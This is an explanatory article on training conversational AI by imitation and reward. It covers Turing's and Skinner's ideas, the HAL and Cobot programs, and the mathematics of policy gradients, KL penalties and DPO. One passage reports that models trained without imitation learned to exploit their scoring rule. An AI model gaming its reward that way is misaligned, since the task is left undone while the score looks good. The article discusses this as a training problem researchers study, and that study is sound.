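# Training a Conversational AI by Mimicry and a Trainer's Feedback, and Why Its Replies Turn Generic

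## What does it mean to train a conversational program by mimicry and feedback?

A conversational program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers ordinary language with ordinary language. Developers usually train one in two stages. In the mimicry (or imitation) stage, the program learns to predict what people wrote or said, and so to reproduce it. In the feedback stage, a trainer judges or corrects the program's replies, and training shifts the program towards the replies the trainer rated highly. The trainer is usually a person but can be another program.

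The idea of training a program by mimicry and feedback came before the technology needed to do it. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing sketched a machine that would learn like a child, and in 1957, the psychologist B. F. Skinner explained human speech as a product of imitation and reward.

*Verbal Behavior* (Skinner, 1957) describes a two-year-old who regularly greeted his father with "Hi, Bobby!" because that was how his father greeted him. A program that learns only by copying can make the same mistake. Suppose it has learned from a log of family messages in which the father always types "Hi, Bobby!" when he comes home. When the father logs on, the program produces "Hi, Bobby!" It has correctly predicted the words that always follow an arrival in the log, but the greeting is wrong because Bobby is the boy.

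The father can put this right in two ways. He can type the greeting he wanted, "Hi, Dad!", for the program to copy. That is a demonstration: an example reply that the model learns to reproduce. Or he can score what the program produces, low for "Hi, Bobby!" and higher for anything better, and let it find the better thing by trying. The score is a reward, a number for how good a reply was, which training tries to raise. After enough rounds of either, "Hi, Dad!" appears when the father arrives. (With scores alone, so might "Hello!", if the father is content with that. It would do equally well for the postman.)

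### Predicting the next word

The programs are language models. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every word that might come next. Strictly speaking, the unit is a token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write a reply, the software picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats until the reply ends. In the mimicry stage, the model predicts each next word in text that people wrote, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the word the person actually wrote gets a higher probability next time.

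Skinner gave an example of how earlier words narrow what a person says next. "Red" on its own may prompt "green", "blue" or "color", and "white" may prompt "black" or "snow", but after "red, white…" an American is most likely to say "blue". Language models use the same regularity, but with much longer stretches of preceding text and an enormous amount of training text. Developers measure that training text in trillions of tokens, and one trillion takes up about 3 to 5 terabytes, according to Lambert's (2026) lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

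Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, why predicting text takes substantial skill. To continue a worked solution that begins "What is 347 × 28?", a model needs a method for multiplying multi-digit numbers. To continue a discussion on a web forum, it needs some representation of the participants, their aims and their writing styles.

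Developers call this long first round of training on general text pretraining. It produces a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. A base model continues whatever text it receives, which is not quite the same as answering. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how two models responded to the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, correctly supplied George W. Bush, then ran on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, replied in two sentences with Bush's name and his dates in office.

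Course slides from the University of Washington give a stranger example, in which a model is asked "What is 2+2?" Fresh from pretraining, the model answered four, added that four becomes 0 when you differentiate it, and then switched to Chinese to discuss how fast one would have to travel to catch up with light. After further training, it replied only that 2 + 2 equals 4. In both pairs, the base model already had the fact but had not learned to give the answer and then stop.

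Post-training is the collective name for all the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Turing estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write a program able to play it, if they never had to throw any work away. He wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets.

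Turing proposed educating the machine partly through rewards and punishments, which he defined purely by their effects. A punishment signal makes the events just before it unlikely to recur, while a reward signal makes them more likely to recur. This definition doesn't assume the machine has feelings, and it would apply almost unchanged to a modern training run.

Turing also saw that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the total number of them. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. Singling out one word from 50,000 takes about 16 yes-or-no answers, even if each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates. A ten-word sentence takes more than 150, whereas a demonstration provides all ten words at once.

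The same arithmetic may explain why mimicry comes first. A model that can already predict text gives most of those 50,000 words almost no chance at any given point. The trainer then only has to choose among a handful of likely words, which can be done with few judgements.

Turing proposed a second, "unemotional" channel for language, which would greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments. The teacher would use it to state facts and give orders, such as an order to do homework, and would need rewards only to teach the machine to obey. The channel carried instructions rather than examples to imitate, so its closest modern counterpart is probably the prompt that a user types. Turing hardly mentions learning by copying in his account.

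Turing did not get far in practice either. Proudfoot's *Child machines* describes an earlier design, the "P-type" machine, which began with an incomplete program. A "pain" signal cancelled a tentative line of the program, and a "pleasure" signal made it permanent. The only programmable computers available to Turing were people with pencil and paper following a set of rules. The machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching, and Turing found the attempt disappointing.

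### Skinner's account of speech

Skinner's work is relevant to copying. He was a behaviourist, a psychologist who explained what people do by their circumstances and the consequences of their past actions. His central term is reinforcement, which means a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely to happen again. Food can reinforce behaviour, and so can a nod, a smile or the word "Right!", because signs of approval often come before other good things.

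Skinner gave the example of teaching a child to name the alligator at the zoo. We could reward the child for saying "alligator" in front of the animal, but the child may never say the word unprompted, and building it up sound by sound may take too long. So the adult says the word first. The child echoes it by combining sounds he or she can already make, and the adult rewards the echo while the alligator is in view. The sight of the animal then begins to prompt the word. The demonstration comes before the reward for much the same reason as in Turing's case of the poem, because reward can only strengthen something that has already happened.

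When a child cannot yet echo well, adults first reinforce anything that vaguely resembles the proper form, then insist on a closer match once such attempts become frequent (*Verbal Behavior*, excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2024). Psychologists call this successive approximation.

Skinner's account differs from today's practice in where imitation comes from. He denied that people have an instinct to imitate, and thought that children copy because adults reward them for it. A language model learns to copy directly from training on prediction, without needing a reward.

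In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) objected that Skinner had stretched "reinforcement" to cover anything a speaker might want or like, so that it no longer explained anything. Chomsky argued that children pick up a good deal of language by casual observation and imitation, without careful shaping, and that they come to produce and understand sentences that are new to them, perhaps because of an inborn capacity for grammar. Part of this also applies to a base model, which produces new sentences without having been rewarded for any, but the model learns from far more language than any child hears.

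Linguists largely followed Chomsky over Skinner. In 2001, Treister-Goren and Hutchens returned to Skinner's account of speech in *Creating AI* and combined it with Turing's child machine in a working program, HAL.

### The same stages in today's assistants

Mimicry now has two parts, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies demonstrations, which are instructions paired with replies that the developers consider good. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that supervised fine-tuning has the same objective as pretraining, to predict the next word, but uses different text. It is therefore still mimicry, even though it belongs to post-training and people choose its examples with care. So a finding that post-training changed a model's replies doesn't establish whether imitation or feedback caused the change.

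Feedback begins with preference learning, which is training on judgements that one reply is better than another. People compare or rank several replies to the same prompt. They cannot judge every reply that a model produces during training, so developers commonly train a second program, the reward model, to predict their judgements. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

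A reward model estimates what people prefer, and people disagree. A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats each judgement as a noisy and partial sign of an underlying standard of quality that nobody can observe directly. A father who scores a greeting himself at least knows what he meant by the score, while a reward model has to infer this from many people's choices.

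In some work, no person judges the replies. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes rewards that come from a fixed rule, which compares the model's output with a reference answer. This works better for arithmetic than for a letter of condolence. The paper's own method makes the distinction between mimicry and feedback even less clear, because it rewards the model for mimicry. The model predicts the next segment of an ordinary text, and the reward depends on how the prediction compares with what the writer wrote.

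### Two open questions

Feedback may add less to mimicry than the name "training" suggests. Marks and colleagues note that a base model already works as a rudimentary assistant if its input is laid out as a dialogue. Researchers did this in 2021 by placing fourteen earlier conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. A textbook exercise in van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, takes students from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning, then straight to using their chatbot. Marks and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly refines a character the model could already play after pretraining, though they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains.

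A model trained only by mimicry cannot tell good text from bad. *From Tokens To Agents* observes that base models reproduce the patterns in their training text indiscriminately, including misinformation and abuse. Careful demonstrations help, but they only show the model good replies, whereas a trainer's score can mark the model's own bad replies as bad.

The other question is why the replies of such programs so often turn generic. A stock reply is one that would fit almost any prompt, such as "I don't know", or a "Hello!" that would suit both a father and a postman. Mimicry is one possible cause, because a phrase that people use everywhere is a fairly safe prediction in any conversation. Approval is another. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. He expected a very large number of satisfactory solutions, and nothing in his description favours the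 interesting ones. Skinner thought that a speaker generally does no more than listeners demand, and mentioned people who talk aimlessly because too much approval has left them with an excessive "desire to please". Neither of them was writing about language models, and a finished assistant is poor evidence for either cause, since imitation and approval have both changed the same parameters. To separate their effects, researchers have to compare models from before and after each training stage.

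## What happened when people first raised a program like a child?

Around 2000, an Israeli company called Artificial Intelligence NV began to raise a program in the way Turing had proposed. Its staff called the program HAL, after the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Anat Treister-Goren, a neurolinguist, headed the department that taught HAL. The chief scientist was Jason Hutchens, who had won the 1996 Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs.

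The two departments worked in a loop. The researchers gave the trainers a program that could learn, and the trainers taught it as much as they could without looking inside it. The trainers then reported what HAL had failed to learn, and the researchers changed the learning methods. According to *Computer babbles like a baby*, a BBC News report (Chen, 2001), Treister-Goren talked to HAL by keyboard every day, sometimes for hours. She kept to topics a small child would know, like balls and visits to the zoo, and read HAL bedtime stories such as *Peter Rabbit*.

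### How HAL learned to talk

HAL began with only the letters of the alphabet and a built-in preference for rewards over punishments, according to Reuters' *Israeli Baby Computer Learning to Be an Adult* (2001). It received text through one channel, and rewards and punishments through another.

HAL contained two statistical models. The first predicted the next symbol from the symbols before it, as a language model does today. Treister-Goren and Hutchens explain that text generated from such a model alone can be novel and surprising but need not relate to the conversation. The second model therefore recorded which behaviour the trainer had rewarded. HAL's replies were a compromise between likely text and rewarded behaviour.

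HAL started with single characters and no information about where one word ended and the next began. It built words by chunking, which means joining two symbols into a new one. For example, it could join "b" to "a" and "l" to "l", then join the results into "ball". After that, it could predict what follows the whole word instead of what follows an "l". HAL learned about half a dozen words from a single page of dialogue this way. Many present-day language models use tokens made by merging pairs in a similar way.

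HAL also grouped symbols into classes. If "juice" and "milk" appeared in similar places, it could put them in one class and apply what it had learned about the more common word to the rarer one. Each class had two members, but a class counted as a symbol and could itself be a member of another class, so large groups soon formed. HAL could assess a new chunk or class only after forming it, and some helped in one place but did harm elsewhere, so the researchers gave it a way to undo them.

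The trainer taught HAL by editing its replies in a chat-style window. For example, if she asked what HAL wanted to drink and it typed "juice ball", she could replace "ball" with "mommy". The interface showed the text she kept in blue, the text she rejected in red and the text she added in green. HAL received a reward for the blue text and a punishment where blue changed to red, since that was where the reply started to go wrong. The green text was an example of what she wanted.

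A single edit could therefore contain a reward, a punishment and a demonstration. This was more precise than the feedback most assistants get now. A reward model typically gives one score to a whole reply, so training needs many replies to distinguish the words that deserved the score from those that didn't. Treister-Goren and Hutchens thought that HAL changed because of the punishments, since nothing would make a program change if it always received rewards. But whenever HAL improved after an edit, the added example might equally have been the cause.

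### The fifteen-month-old

The trainers measured HAL's progress against milestones from research on child language, such as vocabulary size and average utterance length. HAL reached the first milestone when a psycholinguist read a transcript and concluded that HAL conversed like a 15-month-old.

She counted about ten words that HAL produced: mommy, daddy, ball, block, bunny, birdy, juice, dolly, hal and byebye. She credited it with understanding about 60, because it replied relevantly to a trainer who used at least that many. Its utterances averaged 1.5 units (researchers usually count words or meaningful parts of words), and it still babbled, as in "all all ball".

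The figure of 60 is weaker than the figure of ten. When the trainer typed "give me the ball", HAL replied "ball", and when she typed "Give bunny the ball", it replied "bunny". Both replies repeat a word from the trainer's line, which a program can do without connecting that word to anything else.

The psycholinguist also read HAL's mistakes generously. When the trainer asked HAL to say "book", it typed "block" twice. She explained that the two words sound alike to a small child, who hardly hears the "l" in "block". But HAL received only typed characters, so it had never heard either word. "Block" was one of the few words it could produce, and it began with the right letter. Treister-Goren and Hutchens note that she gave this explanation even though she knew HAL was a program.

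She was the only outside evaluator the paper reports for this test. The company supplied an unedited transcript, but the paper doesn't explain how the company chose that conversation. The company also wouldn't disclose the details of its learning algorithms, so nobody outside could rebuild HAL to check the results. The trainers also used the milestones as teaching targets, which further weakened them as a test. They rewarded HAL for the specific behaviour expected at a given age, and the company then judged HAL's age by that behaviour.

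Press accounts overstated the result. Chen wrote that HAL had fooled experts into believing it was human, and Reuters reported that it had fooled child language experts into thinking it was a toddler. The paper describes only one expert, and she knew she was reading a program's output.

### The eighteen-month-old

By August 2001, HAL used about 50 words and understood about 200, according to Reuters. Treister-Goren and Hutchens printed part of a conversation from this stage, in which the trainer rarely had to correct anything. Asked where daddy was, HAL answered "daddy gone". When the trainer agreed to go to the park, HAL replied "take car bye bye". They suggest it probably meant "let's take the car and go to the park". They defend this reading by saying that we interpret other people just as freely.

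HAL's most impressive line is "monkeys eat bananas", which it produced after the trainer agreed to pack some bananas. HAL had copied the phrase from an earlier conversation about a visit to the zoo, but used it at a suitable moment.

Some of the other replies fit the conversation mainly because the trainer adapted to them. When she asked whether HAL wanted to take a book, HAL answered "juice mommy", and she said that they would take some juice as well. She was probably not a strict judge by then. She told Chen that she had tried to call HAL "it" at first but found this harder the more they talked, and that she was attached to "him".

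Four of HAL's eleven replies in the extract contain "bye bye". HAL used it about daddy leaving for work and about the trip to the park. The phrase suits almost any departure, so it is a small example of a stock reply, though eleven lines about going out are too few to establish a habit. Treister-Goren and Hutchens had noticed more generally that repetition soon made HAL seem predictable and less intelligent, and that replies that ignored the context soon became dull too. The replies that impressed them most were unexpected but still made sense in the conversation.

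### What became of HAL

The company expected to finish the job quickly. Hutchens told Reuters it would take about a decade to bring HAL's language from a toddler's level to an adult's. Jack Dunietz, who ran the company, hoped to start producing primitive versions within a year. He imagined a personal assistant that would book a flight to Japan, choose the seat, and arrange a hotel and a rental car. He told Chen that by 2010 computers like HAL would talk naturally with people and manage their schedules.

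The field was still far from this a few years later. Robert Epstein, the first director of the Loebner Prize, wrote in September 2007 that conversational programs had, by some measures, made relatively little progress since ELIZA, a 1960s program that relied on simple tricks. His assessment appears in the introduction to Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2009).

HAL's later history is less clear. *megahal jason hutchens and ai ltd nv* (2010), a post on a personal blog, reports that Hutchens left the company in 2001. By 2010, the company's website offered a chatbot, an iPhone app and a way for visitors to train their own bots. The blogger found the chatbot more advanced than the 15-month-old HAL, but thought that talking to it was not very different from talking to HAL or ELIZA. The blogger found no news about the training of infant programs. One person's brief search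 doesn't rule out later work, but the company does not seem to have produced an adult HAL.

One likely obstacle was that a single trainer could type too little text. HAL's makers wanted it to learn language from its trainer, as they believed a child does. A trainer who typed 40 words a minute for three hours every day would produce about 26 million words in ten years. Today's base models learn from trillions of tokens, nearly all of which people wrote for other purposes.

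### Cobot and its 254 trainers

While Treister-Goren was teaching HAL, a program called Cobot was learning from the many users of LambdaMOO, a text-only online world that Pavel Curtis of the research laboratory Xerox PARC founded in 1990. Users moved between the rooms of a virtual mansion, where they chatted and typed verbs such as "hug" or "comfort" to act on one another. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty people.

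Cobot was popular before anyone could train it. It counted who did what to whom in its presence, and users could ask it who interacted with them most or who behaved like them. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that when this service opened, actions directed at Cobot rose from 3 in every 1,000 events in the room to more than 50. Cobot also learned by a kind of mimicry, using its records of how people treated one another to work out how to respond to each of them.

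In *Cobot* (2001), Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let the program act unprompted and learn from users' approval. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, comment on the mood of the room or introduce two users to each other. Four actions started a topic, either by announcing that Cobot wanted to discuss sports or politics or by quoting a sentence from one of those sections of the *Boston Globe*. The last two started a "roll call", a local word game in which one user announced, for example, "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who felt the same joined in. Cobot built its roll calls from words someone had recently used.

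Anyone could train Cobot by typing "reward" or "punish". Friendly or hostile verbs that users already had, such as "hug" and "spank", counted as weaker signals. Cobot credited all feedback to its latest unprompted action, which was sometimes a mistake because a user might have been hugging it for answering a question.

Cobot learned each user's preferences separately, then mixed the preferences of whoever was in the room. In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a longer account of the experiment, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) explain why they decided against one shared set of preferences. They expected a few users to do far more training than the rest and did not want those users' tastes to dominate. They also thought people would lose interest in training Cobot unless they soon saw an effect, and a separate record for each person made learning faster.

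Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. At most about one action in twenty drew a reward or punishment. Of those users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. One enthusiast, identified as User M, gave 594 of the rewards and punishments, or nearly a fifth.

For most users, Cobot learned almost nothing and kept choosing the nine actions about equally often. Those users had given too little feedback to reveal a preference, and may not have had a consistent one. User M consistently preferred roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them for that user with a probability of 0.99. User S preferred comments on the mood of the room, and Cobot's probability of choosing those rose to 0.38, compared with 0.11 if it chose at random.

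A few users' preferences depended on the circumstances. User O seemed to dislike roll calls most when there had already been several, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. User P followed Cobot to its home, a room where it was usually alone, and rewarded different behaviour there.

Cobot's average reward fell during training, although a program that is learning successfully should normally earn more. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. Users of LambdaMOO valued novelty, so an action that delighted them in May might annoy them by October. Users also stopped bothering to reward Cobot once it behaved as they wished. Users M and S gave less feedback of both kinds over time, even though Cobot had learned what they liked. This fits the second explanation, but they may also have grown bored with training. A trainer's silence is hard to interpret, and developers who now ask people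 to compare replies avoid the problem by requiring an answer.

### Copying and reward in the two programs

User M's rewards removed nearly all the variety in the kinds of action Cobot took for that user. The remarks themselves still varied, because each roll call took its words from recent conversation. This is a simple case of approval narrowing a program's behaviour without imitation. Cobot started with no preference among the nine actions, and it narrowed its choice only for people who rewarded it for doing so.

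Cobot's words came from its programmers, the newspaper and other users, and these rewards affected only which kind of remark it made. Choosing one of nine actions takes little more information than three yes-or-no answers, so a few hundred responses from one person were ample. HAL had the harder task of assembling words from characters, which it learned largely by predicting its trainer's text. Turing's arithmetic about rewards would lead us to expect that rewards could teach a program to choose among a few actions, but that its words would have to come largely from elsewhere.

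Cobot also provides better evidence than HAL that reward changed a program's behaviour. Isbell and colleagues found that Cobot's choices shifted strongly towards roll calls when User M was in the room, compared with its choices overall. Treister-Goren and Hutchens report no such comparison for HAL. A version of HAL that only predicted its trainer's text might also have answered "daddy gone", and a version that received the green examples without the punishments might have learned just as fast. To find out, they would have needed to train several copies of HAL on the same conversations, leaving out the rewards for one and the examples for another.

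## How do imitation and reward change the same model?

Imitation and reward both adjust the model's parameters, which changes how likely it is to produce particular words. Imitation makes the trainer's words more probable, while reward makes the model's own words more or less probable, depending on how they scored.

### What one demonstration does

Suppose the program that greets the father has written "Hi," and must choose the next word. It computes a score for every word it knows, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For simplicity, suppose it considers only three words, with probabilities of 0.90 for "Bobby", 0.08 for "there" and 0.02 for "Dad". The father types "Hi, Dad!" for it to copy.

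Training needs a measure of how badly the model predicted this demonstration. The usual one, the imitation loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the demonstrated words:

loss = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

Here w₁ to wₙ are the words of the demonstration, and the bar means "given the words before it". A model that gave every word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. "Dad", with a probability of 0.02, adds about 3.9 to the loss, but at 0.50 it would add only 0.7.

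Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) show in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* how one update changes the scores. Each word's score changes by its target minus its current probability, where the target is 1 for the demonstrated word and 0 for the others. So "Dad" goes up by 0.98, "Bobby" goes down by 0.90 and "there" goes down by 0.08. If the scores moved by these amounts, the new probabilities would be about 0.11 for "Dad", 0.74 for "Bobby" and 0.15 for "there". "There" becomes more probable even though its score falls, because the score for "Bobby" falls much more. Real updates are far smaller. They also change the parameters that produce the scores, so one correction can affect what the model writes in other conversations.

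The push weakens as the model learns. Once "Dad" has a probability of 0.99, another copy of the same demonstration raises its score by only 0.01. The update also lowers the score of every alternative in proportion to its probability, whether it was a mistake or a good greeting that the father didn't type.

Pretraining applies this loss to every word of a text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers usually leave the user's prompt out of the loss, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so that the model learns to write replies rather than users' questions.

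### What one reward does

With a reward, the model writes a reply first and the trainer scores it. The standard method for learning from the score is the policy gradient ("policy" is the usual word for a model that chooses actions):

change in parameters ∝ (r(y) − r̄) × ∇ log p(y)

Here y is the reply, r(y) is its reward, and r̄ is the model's average reward for that prompt. The last term, ∇ log p(y), is the direction to move the parameters to make y more probable. The update therefore makes replies with above-average reward more probable and those with below-average reward less probable.

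The formula comes from trying to raise the average reward, which is the sum of p(y) × r(y) over all possible replies. The gradient of this sum has a term r(y) × ∇p(y) for each reply, and ∇p(y) equals p(y) × ∇log p(y). The gradient is therefore the average of r(y) × ∇log p(y) over replies the model writes, so the developers can estimate it by sampling a few replies and scoring them. They don't need to know how the trainer chose the scores. Subtracting r̄ from the reward doesn't change the result on average, because the probabilities add up to 1, but it makes the estimate much less noisy.

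Ranzato and colleagues point out how close this is to imitation. The word scores change by the same rule as before, except that the target is the word the model wrote and the whole update is multiplied by r(y) − r̄. This trains the model to copy what it wrote when its reward is above its average, and pushes it away from what it wrote when the reward is below.

Suppose the father scores "Hi, Bobby!" at −1, "Hi there!" at 0 and "Hi, Dad!" at +1. The program averages −0.88 because it nearly always writes "Hi, Bobby!". "Hi, Dad!" beats that average by 1.88, so each time the program writes it, the update toward it is almost twice as strong as one from a demonstration, but the program writes it only once in fifty attempts. "Hi there!" beats the average by only 0.88 but appears four times as often. A bland reply can therefore become more likely early in training just because it scores better than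 the program's usual reply.

Some developers estimate r̄ by averaging the scores of other replies to the same prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train the early assistants, instead trains another network to predict the reward. PPO also limits how much a single update can change the probabilities.

### Why reward alone fails at first

A model that cannot yet form a sentence almost never writes anything worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues worked with vocabularies of around 10,000 words, which allow about 10⁴⁰ different ten-word sentences. They tried using a policy gradient to train randomly initialized models to summarize text, translate, and caption images, but never got it to work within a reasonable time.

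Imitation narrows the search. A random model effectively chooses among about 10,000 words at each step, whereas one that Ranzato and colleagues trained by imitation chose among roughly 50. That reduces the number of possible ten-word sequences to about 10¹⁷, and the model's attempts are now enough like sentences that some are better than others. The researchers therefore trained by imitation first, then used reward to train the last two or three words of each sentence, then a few more, until reward applied to the whole sentence.

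Zhang, Yu and Xu (2017), in *Listen, Interact and Talk*, had the same problem with a program that learned to talk about four objects placed around it. A simulated teacher gave +1 for exactly the expected sentence and −1 for anything else. With reward alone, the learner could keep getting −1, and it scored 0% on the later tests. If every reply gets −1, the average is also −1, so the policy gradient's r(y) − r̄ term is always zero and the model learns nothing.

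Without imitation training first, a model sometimes learns to earn reward without doing the task well. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), models had to write sensible sentences containing given concepts. Those that skipped imitation training learned to exploit the scoring rule, even when the researchers penalized repetition.

There are ways around this weakness of the usual method. *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient* (2017) attributes it to the gap between what a new model writes and what earns a reward. Its method draws training text from a mixture of the two, so it can begin without imitation. This requires some advance knowledge of which texts would score well, and a person judging one reply at a time could not easily provide it. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (2021) describes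 another method that can train a text generator from scratch.

More recently, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reward without any supervised fine-tuning. This skipped the demonstrations but kept pretraining, which is the much larger part of the mimicry stage. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition was already 15.6% before reward training and rose to 77.9%, as Türkoğlu (2026) recounts in *Large Language Models*.

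### One score for many words

Suppose the program writes "Hi, Bobby! How was the traffic?" and the father gives it a low score. In the simpler algorithms, every word of a reply is weighted by the same r(y) − r̄, so the update makes the good question about traffic less probable along with "Bobby".

Over many replies, some of these mistakes cancel out. If the question about traffic appears as often in good replies as in bad ones, the pushes up and down roughly balance, while "Bobby" keeps being pushed down. But longer replies have more words to sort out. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, puts an ordinary reply at about 500 tokens and a solution to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000. Models repairing software in one set-up averaged about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns. If a model takes one wrong action on the third turn, dozens of correct actions can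 receive the same penalty.

Reward can also strengthen words that merely accompany a successful answer. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about pictures, notes that a rewarded answer may contain generic templates beside the words that answer the question. A uniform reward strengthens both, so stock phrases could spread even if no trainer particularly liked them. The paper's remedy gives more of the credit to words that depend on the picture and the question, but leaves penalties uniform.

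There are many other remedies. PPO's extra network estimates the expected reward at each token, though researchers still debate how good those estimates are. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses the reward model itself to estimate which words helped. Zhang's survey includes 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026, so the problem still seems to be unsolved.

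### How far feedback moves the model

If training pursued reward and nothing else, the best possible model would give only the highest-scoring reply, every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this holds even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. Developers have therefore usually added a KL penalty, a cost for moving far from the model that the mimicry stage produced. Training then tries to maximize:

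average reward − b × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(y) / p₀(y)) over the new model's replies, where p₀(y) is the old model's probability of giving reply y and p(y) is the new model's. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new model more often gives replies that the old one rarely gave. b sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Writing both terms as one sum gives:

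Σ p(y) × [r(y) − b log(p(y) / p₀(y))]

Now define a target, p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z, where Z is whatever total makes the target probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it in turns the sum into b log Z minus b times the KL divergence between p and p*. The first part is fixed. The second can never be less than zero, and it reaches zero only when p equals p*. So the best model is the target itself:

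new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / b)

Suppose that after the mimicry stage a model answers a prompt with a stock reply half the time, an off-topic reply 40% of the time and an apt reply 10% of the time. With b = 0.5, the stock reply keeps its weight of 0.50, because exp(0) is 1. The apt reply's weight becomes 0.10 × exp(2), or 0.74, and the off-topic reply's becomes 0.40 × exp(−2), or 0.05. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.29, gives the new probabilities. The table also shows a stronger and a weaker penalty.

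| Reply | Reward | Old probability | New, b = 2 | New, b = 0.5 | New, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Apt | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Off-topic | −1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

With the strong penalty, the stock reply becomes more common. Its reward is zero, but that is above the old model's average of −0.3, and the replies that disappear are mostly the off-topic ones. With the weak penalty, the apt reply replaces all the others.

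A reply that starts with a probability of zero stays there, whatever its reward, because feedback in this formula only reweights the replies that mimicry made possible. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, but the practical effect is similar for very unlikely replies. At b = 0.5, a brilliant reply with an old probability of one in a billion and a reward of 1 would rise to about six in a billion. It would need a reward of about 10 to become as likely as the stock reply.

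*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that actual training only approximates this solution. Many developers have also dropped the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several groups that improved performance without it, and Lambert reports that developers often switch it off when training for reasoning. Without the penalty, the formula sets no limit on how far the model can move. But with the policy gradient, the model still learns only from replies it writes, so a reply that mimicry made extremely rare will probably never get a score.

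### Learning from comparisons

So far the father has given each reply a number. Raters more often choose the better of two replies, and a reward model turns their choices into numbers. It normally relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two replies have equal rewards, each has a 50% predicted chance of being the one the rater prefers. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. To build the reward model, developers usually take a copy of the language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. This is the same loss used in imitation training, except that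 the model learns to copy raters' choices between two replies instead of the next word.

Only the gaps between rewards matter, so adding 100 to every reward would change nothing, and a reward of 1 has no meaning on its own. Raters also disagree in their choices. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known projects in which raters agreed 68% and 72% of the time, which limits how well any program can predict an individual rater.

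Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, runs the formula for the best model backwards, to find the reward that would have produced a given change in probability:

r(y) = b log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + b log Z

Z is hard to compute, since it is a sum over every possible reply. But it is the same for all replies to one prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from another. In the example with b = 0.5, the first term is about 0.87 for the apt reply and −0.13 for the stock one. The difference is 1, which is exactly the gap between their rewards. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that involves only the language model and its old copy:

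loss = −log σ(b log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − b log(p(B) / p₀(B)))

Here A is the reply the rater preferred, B is the one they rejected, and σ(x) means 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Each update makes A more probable and B less probable. The update is largest for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

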